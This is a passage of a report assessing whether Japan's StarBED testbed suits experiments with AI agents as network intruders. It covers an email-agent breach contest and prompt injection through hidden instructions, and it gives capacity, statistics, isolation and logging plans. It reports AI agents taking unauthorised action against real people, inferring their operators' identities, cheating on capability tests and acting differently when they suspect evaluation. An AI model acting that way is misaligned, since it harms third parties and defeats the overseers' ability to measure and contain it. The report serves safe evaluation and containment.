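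### People against an AI agent

The AI Breach Challenge, which NICT is organising with MITRE, will test an AI agent instead of a model that only answers questions. MITRE is an American non-profit that works for public bodies and maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. CREATE began working with MITRE in October 2025 and has contributed a case study to ATLAS. In the study, CREATE warns that hidden instructions in outside text can manipulate the software that connects a model to its tools.

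The first contest is due to take place on 16 and 17 December 2026 at George Mason University in Arlington, Virginia, according to 日本時事新聞's *NICTと米MITRE、AIエージェントの弱点探す競技会を12月に米国で 初回はメール代行AI* (2026). The target is an agent that reads and sends email, manages a calendar and looks up contacts for an office worker. Teams of two to four people will have 24 hours to make it do things its user never intended, or to obtain protected information. They will start at noon in the university's building and continue remotely overnight.

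The organisers will provide an isolated environment with a mail server, a calendar and a contacts system. Participants must not attack anything outside it. If they find an unintended way into a system, they must report it and not use it. This reporting rule would be worth copying for AI intrusion experiments, although an experimenter could not rely on an agent to obey it.

The contest's preliminary rules allow AI tools, so some of the work may be one AI probing another, but the registered team members have to direct the attack. The contest could show which defences of an email agent hold up. It will give hardly any evidence about how well an AI can attack, because the teams will differ in their people, tools and ideas.

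NICT wants to use the results in its research on evaluating and defending agents, and plans further contests with other kinds of agent. It may publish a report with MITRE afterwards. The accounts of the contest, of CREATE's platform and of the active evaluation platform do not mention StarBED.

Another Japanese agency, IPA, is closer to using AI as the attacker. 日本時事新聞 also mentions the economy minister's plan to set up a team of "white hackers" there by the end of November, which would run mock attacks with AI to find weak points. This is probably the team described in the government's November cybersecurity package. It would look for flaws in particular systems so they can be fixed, whereas UK AISI compares models on the same network.

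## How far StarBED meets the needs of AI intrusion experiments

StarBED has far more capacity than any published AI intrusion experiment is known to have used. It is weaker on access to AI models, and it lacks a team whose job is to attack networks with them. NICT has not published an experiment of this kind on StarBED, so every assessment in the table is inferred from other uses of the testbed.

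| Need | How well StarBED meets it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Very well | Nobody has published a trial with AI agents |
| Realism | Partly | No staff at work on the copies |
| Fast reset | Probably well | No timings for the current software |
| Correct builds | Partly | No failure rates |
| Isolation | Well from the internet, less certainly inside | One management network for all servers |
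| Access to models | Poorly | No graphics processors listed |
| Active defenders | Possibly well | People can't repeat a test hundreds of times |
| Logging | Partly | Tools made for trainees and malware |
| Unpublished scenarios | Partly | Many trainees know the existing ones |
| Permanent staff and mandate | Poorly | Weekday support, and no assignment to do this work |

### Copies and runs per week

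Suppose the test network has 20 machines, about as many as one team manages in a Hardening contest. The number of copies that fit on StarBED then depends on three assumptions:

- Every machine is virtual and has 8 gigabytes of memory.
- The machines share base disk images, and each stores up to 5 gigabytes of its own changes.
- Most machines are idle most of the time, so 60 of them can share the 56 processor cores of one server.

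One copy takes 160 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk. Three copies fit on a server, leaving 32 gigabytes of memory and 180 gigabytes of disk for the host's software and the base images. The 256 servers that NICT installed in 2023 could therefore hold 768 copies. If each machine in a copy had its own 40-gigabyte disk image instead, one copy would fill two servers and the total would fall to 128.

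The number of runs possible in a week depends on how long each one takes. Constantin gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra on UK AISI's hardest range. Slots of 24 and 48 hours would fit these medians and leave at least an hour to restore and check the network, but would cut off some slower runs. A week has room for seven 24-hour slots or three 48-hour slots.

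NICT is unlikely to lend the whole testbed to one project, so the table also covers a loan of 64 servers, four of them kept as spares.

| Servers and arrangement | Copies at once | Runs per week, 24-hour slots | Runs per week, 48-hour slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256, three copies per server | 768 | 5,376 | 2,304 |
| All 256, separate disk images | 128 | 896 | 384 |
| 60 in use, three copies per server | 180 | 1,260 | 540 |
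| 60 in use, one copy per server | 60 | 420 | 180 |

Even the most cautious arrangement allows 420 runs a week, compared with the 12 that UK AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. If UK AISI's network were like the one in this example, four StarBED servers could have hosted all 12 runs at once.

These figures come from a specification, and a working system would probably manage less. Sixty copies would require 1,200 virtual machines, twice as many as JAIST built in its largest timing test. An agent that scans the whole network or guesses passwords keeps many machines busy at once, and three such agents on one server could slow each other down. Researchers would need to measure this slowdown before comparing models, because it could make an agent seem less capable than it is.

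Running the AI model would be expensive at larger scales. At the median of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, 420 runs would cost about $71,000. Filling all of StarBED for a week would cost about $900,000. At 150 yen to the dollar, the FY2026 draft budget for all of NICT's security training would cover about 11 weeks of this.

### Why ten runs are too few

If an agent fails in all of its runs, its true success rate might still be well above zero. If the runs are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on the success rate, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With ten runs the bound is 26 per cent, which means that if the true rate were higher, ten straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

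| Runs, all failures | Upper bound on the true success rate (95%, one-sided) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even a low success rate matters because a criminal can try many times. An agent that succeeds in 3 per cent of attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in a hundred independent attempts. Ten runs without a success therefore give little reassurance about a model, and a hundred would give much more.

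Comparing defences takes even more runs. Suppose a security product lowers an agent's success rate from 50 to 40 per cent. Researchers would need about 385 runs with the product and 385 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The 60 servers with one copy each could complete these runs in two weeks, and using the model would cost about $130,000. StarBED's size would be useful for this kind of experiment.

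Some tests don't need a large, fixed number of runs. An agent that succeeds in each of its first 20 runs probably doesn't need another 80. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

Running the agent a hundred times on one network gives a good estimate of how often it breaks into that network, but little information about how it would do on others. If the network happens to contain a weakness that the agent knows well, every run benefits from it. Ten runs on each of ten different networks would usually be more informative about general ability, but would require designing nine more networks.

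### Realism beyond the first PC

For CYDER and STARDUST, NICT has built networks larger and more varied than a 20-machine office. But STARDUST's intruders mostly stayed on the first PC, so there is little evidence of how convincing an AI agent would find the rest of such a network.

The agent may also notice that it is in a test. In April 2026 UK AISI described an AI agent that it had put in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research there. A StarBED network could easily contain similar clues, such as a host name from Nomi or a leftover setup script.

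This matters if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. UK AISI found that newer Anthropic models carried out fewer unauthorised attacks in simulated tests, according to ITmedia NEWS's *「Claude Mythos 5」、危害の兆候を顧みず実在の開発者を標的に* (2026). But those models mentioned much more often that they were being evaluated, so the institute couldn't tell whether their conduct had really improved. This is a serious problem for experiments that test whether an agent stays within its instructions, but probably a smaller one for those that openly tell the agent to break in and only test whether it can.

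Programs that imitate office work would help, and NICT's STARDUST staff know how to fill a PC with mail and documents. Nobody has measured how much of this an AI agent needs. Researchers could find out by running the same agent on a network with these additions and on one without them, which again would take a few hundred runs.

### Resetting and checking the copies

Resetting a virtual machine mostly means discarding its changes and restarting it from the base image. This normally takes minutes, so the hour allowed in the calculation is generous. If the agent may have got into the host server, operators would also have to rewrite that server, which would take longer.

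NICT's *StarBED Features & Advantages* lists "clean environments" as an advantage, but NICT has not published reset times for TENTOU, its current software. It is also unclear whether TENTOU can easily reset one copy while the others continue. AI runs finish at different times, and if every copy had to wait for the slowest run, most of the servers would sit idle for hours.

Errors in building the machines are a bigger worry. If 1 per cent of machines had a fault, about 18 per cent of 20-machine copies would contain at least one faulty machine. In the worst case, where any fault makes the attack impossible, an agent with a true success rate of 50 per cent would appear to succeed only 41 per cent of the time. That nine-point drop is almost as large as the effect of the security product in the earlier example.

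STARDUST's automatic checks and a trial run of any planted route are a good starting point. If a network has no planted route, operators could compare every copy with one that specialists have examined by hand.

Such a comparison would miss a mistake that all the copies share, like the setup error in UK AISI's hardest range. An independent review of the original and a few trial runs would be more useful for catching this kind of mistake than more automation.

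### Isolation in a shared facility

StarBED's record with live malware and hacking contests is encouraging. But unlike ordinary malware, which follows its program, the strongest AI agents investigate whatever they find and write new tools. UK AISI takes the possibility of escape seriously, and in March 2026 it published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers.

StarBED has enough spare capacity to isolate runs more strongly by placing only one copy on each physical server. An agent that breaks out of its virtual machine would then still not share hardware with another run. This reduces capacity by two thirds but leaves 420 runs a week on 60 servers. An agent could still reach other runs through the shared management network unless operators blocked or unplugged that network's ports during a run.

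In 2026, AI agents under test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8 per cent) covered by UK AISI's *Incident Report*. At that rate, a trial of ten runs has a 43 per cent chance of showing no such behaviour, so a first week without incident at StarBED would not prove that an agent was safe to run there. The true rate probably also differs between models, since the 122 runs included several.

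An accident at a shared public facility affects more than the experiment that caused it. StarBED's other users may have unreleased products on its servers, and the site has had lines to outside research networks. NICT might have to halt everyone's work while it investigated. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its testing after it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time, and reconsidered how it designs the tests.

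NICT would need at least the same measures. An Australian government guide, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), also recommends limited permissions, short-lived login credentials that operators can revoke quickly, and practice in shutting an experiment down. It warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on the model's own safeguards. NICT's tool for physically disconnecting an exercise network would help only if somebody is there to use it.

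UK AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. StarBED's support desk closes at weekends, so an agent that misbehaved there on a Friday evening could go unnoticed by the desk for more than 60 hours. Researchers should either staff the experiment around the clock or arrange for it to stop automatically when monitoring fails.

### Reaching the model

Experiments on an isolated test network can still use the leading AI models, which customers normally reach over the internet, because the model doesn't have to be inside the network it attacks. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes an approach in which the model's tools run in an isolated environment, which limits the model's access to outside systems. A control program can pass each command into the test network and send the resulting text back to the model.

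On StarBED, one server could act as this relay. It would have one connection to the test network and another through a strict firewall that allows traffic only to the model company's service. The 20 machines under attack would have no internet connection. This design is an inference from StarBED's equipment, which gives every server four ports for experiments. NICT would have to approve the outside connection.

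The relay would then be the weakest point, because it is the only computer connected to both sides. It should therefore only pass on the agent's commands, not run them. Even so, a flaw in the relay might let an agent reach more than the model service. A fully sealed testbed doesn't have this risk.

Sealing off the test machines also makes the test less realistic, because real attackers use the internet to look up manuals and download tools. The Next Web (2026) reported in August that security specialists were debating whether test environments should have controlled internet access, since accurate measurement needs conditions close to a real attack. Testers have since moved towards closed networks. Anthropic announced in October that it would end live internet access in all its internal tests, and UK AISI decided to run its hacking challenges offline until it had stronger access controls.

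NICT's old "mimetic internet" suggests a compromise. Researchers could keep the network closed but put local copies of software manuals, program libraries and common tools inside it. An agent would then be less likely to fail only because it could not look something up. It still could not exploit a live online service, so the results might understate what an agent can do on the open internet.

#### Models that run inside

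The alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It would let NICT close the outside line completely. Researchers could also keep the same model for years, whereas a company may change or withdraw a model it offers online.

The drawback of open-weight models is that they are less capable than the newest closed models. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that recent open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The comparison did not cover the jump in ability that began in April with Claude Mythos Preview. Just seven months after that model's first complete attack on a weakly defended network, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened one in tests, so a lag of this length can make a very large difference. Testing open-weight models is still valuable because criminals can download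 the same models and remove their safeguards.

Large models normally run on graphics processors, and StarBED probably has none. NICT lists the current servers' processors, memory, disks and network ports, but no graphics processors. NICT describes its "AI Data Testbed" as a collection of datasets, so that doesn't provide them either.

StarBED's ordinary processors are poorly suited to running AI models. A model with a trillion parameters takes about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, twice what a StarBED server has. A smaller model would fit but run slowly. Even at 100 tokens a second, input and output combined, it would take more than 11 days to use the 100 million tokens that UK AISI allowed per attempt in April.

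Japan has suitable machines elsewhere. ABCI's *Computing Resource* describes an AI computing facility with 6,128 graphics processors. In March 2026 NICT announced plans to buy a computer with at least 560 graphics processors for its language-model evaluation platform. The computer would be installed in Kyoto Prefecture, not at StarBED's site in Nomi, and delivery would begin in FY2027 at the earliest. Judging by the listed memory speeds, each of its graphics processors would read memory more than 20 times as fast as a whole StarBED server.

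A private line between one of these computers and Nomi would allow an experiment to run without a connection to the public internet. NICT has not announced such a link, and the planned computer is already intended for other work. It may be simpler to bring one or two servers with graphics processors to StarBED, which has let users connect their own equipment, according to NICT. Those servers would be enough for a first experiment, though probably not for running 60 agents at once.

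#### Models without safeguards

Even with a perfect relay, researchers may need a different version of a model, because the one companies sell to the public may refuse to attack anything.

UK AISI itself has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). NICT would also need companies to agree to share models, either directly or through Japan's AI Safety Institute. NICT has offices in Washington and works with American partners, which may help, but there is no public evidence that any company has given it a model without safeguards for intrusion tests.

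### Defenders and records

StarBED's most unusual asset might be its users. UK AISI's ranges have mostly lacked active defenders, while NICT trains thousands of defenders a year and hosts contests in which teams protect a network during an attack. If an AI agent replaced the organisers as the attacker in a Hardening contest, researchers could see how quickly the teams notice it and whether they stop it. NICT has not announced such a plan.

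Human defenders cannot repeat an experiment many times under the same conditions, because they learn from each attempt and tire after a day. A contest with ten teams gives only ten results, so differences in the teams' skills could hide the difference between two agents. CYDER trainees would be even less suitable because they mostly investigate attacks that have already happened. They would also have to agree to face an AI agent instead of a scenario that the organisers control.

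Automatic defences are better than human defenders for experiments with hundreds of runs. Each copy of the test network could contain the same detection product, set to isolate any PC that triggers an alert. Experienced analysts could then review recordings from a sample of the runs and mark when they would have intervened. This would give an estimate of how often the agent would get caught, but it wouldn't show how the agent would react to a live opponent.

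Records are also essential for detecting cheating, which UK AISI said in July it had found in all its cyber capability tests. An agent might, for example, find the answer in a file that the organisers forgot to delete. A system that records only "payroll file copied: yes" would count this as a successful break-in.

StarBED's operators can record traffic centrally, and NICT has tools that capture screens, disks and memory. CYDERANGE's records of mouse movements and open windows are less useful, since an AI agent usually types commands. Experimenters would need to record every command, its output and the model's messages with synchronised timestamps, and store them on a server that the agent can't reach.

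Somebody must then read the records. A 15-hour run can produce far more text than a person can check, and 420 runs would take a large team. UK AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely. NICT could use Transect instead of building its own tool, but would still need specialists to decide whether an unusual success was legitimate.

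### Networks that models have not seen

A published exercise is a poor test of an AI model because the solution may be in its training data. NICT keeps most details of its CYDER networks private, but thousands of people have taken the courses, and some scenarios have run for several years. Cyber Colosseo's vulnerable networks are probably too old to be a safe alternative. JAIST's open-source sample exercises are convenient for testing the equipment but would be the worst choice for measuring a model's ability.

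NICT's scenario software might help by changing the details of a network for each group of runs. It is less clear whether the software can produce a different route of attack. New names and addresses stop an agent from repeating a memorised answer, but they do not change the difficult idea behind the attack.

Commercial models add another way for information to leak, because every command and reply passes through the model company's servers. The company could in principle reconstruct much of the network from the first few runs. A contract could forbid it to keep the text or train on it, but NICT would have to trust the company to comply. NICT says its contracts with outside users include strict rules on confidential information, and an agreement with a model company would need equally strict ones.

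The supply of new networks may limit the whole programme. Zero Energy took five months to build, and at that pace one team would finish about two such networks a year, while the servers in Nomi could run each one hundreds of times in its first week.

### Staff and mandate

StarBED already has permanent staff who maintain servers and help users, and NICT has other permanent teams for exercises and for AI security. None of these teams has a published assignment to test AI agents as intruders. UK AISI needed several of its own teams and help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to recover from its incident, which suggests that a part-time project would be too small.

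Outside researchers need a joint research contract with NICT to use StarBED, according to a 2026 poster by Nagano. This requirement could help with hostile experiments because both sides would have to agree in writing on who may stop a run and who is responsible for damage. But it would also slow down urgent tests, such as those a government wants before a company releases a new model.

Japan's AI Safety Institute might supply part of the mandate. Japan belongs to an international network of government institutes that shares methods for testing AI and has completed its first guide to good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Membership should help the institute learn from other countries' mistakes. It doesn't provide servers, money or access to models, so the institute would still need NICT and the companies.

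### Would rented cloud servers be enough?

For most experiments of the size published so far, rented cloud servers are probably enough. If a virtual machine costs ten cents an hour, a network of 20 would cost about $31 for a 15.4-hour run, much less than the $168 for the model. The 770 runs in the comparison of a security product would cost about $24,000 in server time and $130,000 in model usage. Windows licences and storage might double the server cost, but the model would still cost more.

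Cloud customers can also add servers within minutes and stop paying when the experiment ends. StarBED's minimum loan was only one server for one day, according to NICT's *StarBED3とは？*, an older description of the service. But StarBED has a fixed number of machines, and users must apply in advance. SpecterOps already hosts ready-made ranges, and UK AISI appears to use cloud services for its own research platform, since it has used AI models to search that platform for cloud configuration mistakes.

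Low running costs are therefore a good argument against building a new testbed for ordinary office networks, but a weaker one against using StarBED, because Japan has already bought the servers. NICT's published records don't show whether any of them are idle. If some are, NICT could use them for little more than the cost of electricity and staff.

StarBED is most clearly useful for experiments that need physical equipment. A cloud company will not normally let a customer plug in a water company's control computer, a hospital device or a particular firewall. Researchers in Nomi could connect the actual device to an emulated office network and see whether an agent that breaks into the network can also reach the device. Some weaknesses exist only in the hardware or its built-in software, and a virtual copy would not contain them. However, real devices are expensive to duplicate and slow to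 reset, so such an experiment might have ten runs a week instead of hundreds.

StarBED's usefulness for experiments on very large networks is less certain. It could hold a single network of several thousand virtual machines, with control over its switches that cloud customers usually don't have. Experiments on such a network could show whether an agent loses its way in a large organisation or spreads faster than defenders can isolate PCs. But cloud companies have many more servers and can imitate most of the switching in software, and no published AI intrusion experiment has shown a need for a network that large.

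Public control of StarBED might matter most to the government. A realistic copy of a ministry's network would reveal its layout and weaknesses, and officials may not want it on a foreign company's servers. At StarBED they could decide who enters the building, disconnect the outside lines and keep the recordings. That control is incomplete if the attacker is a commercial model, because the model's owner still receives the commands and replies. For its most sensitive networks, Japan would need a model that runs entirely on computers it controls.
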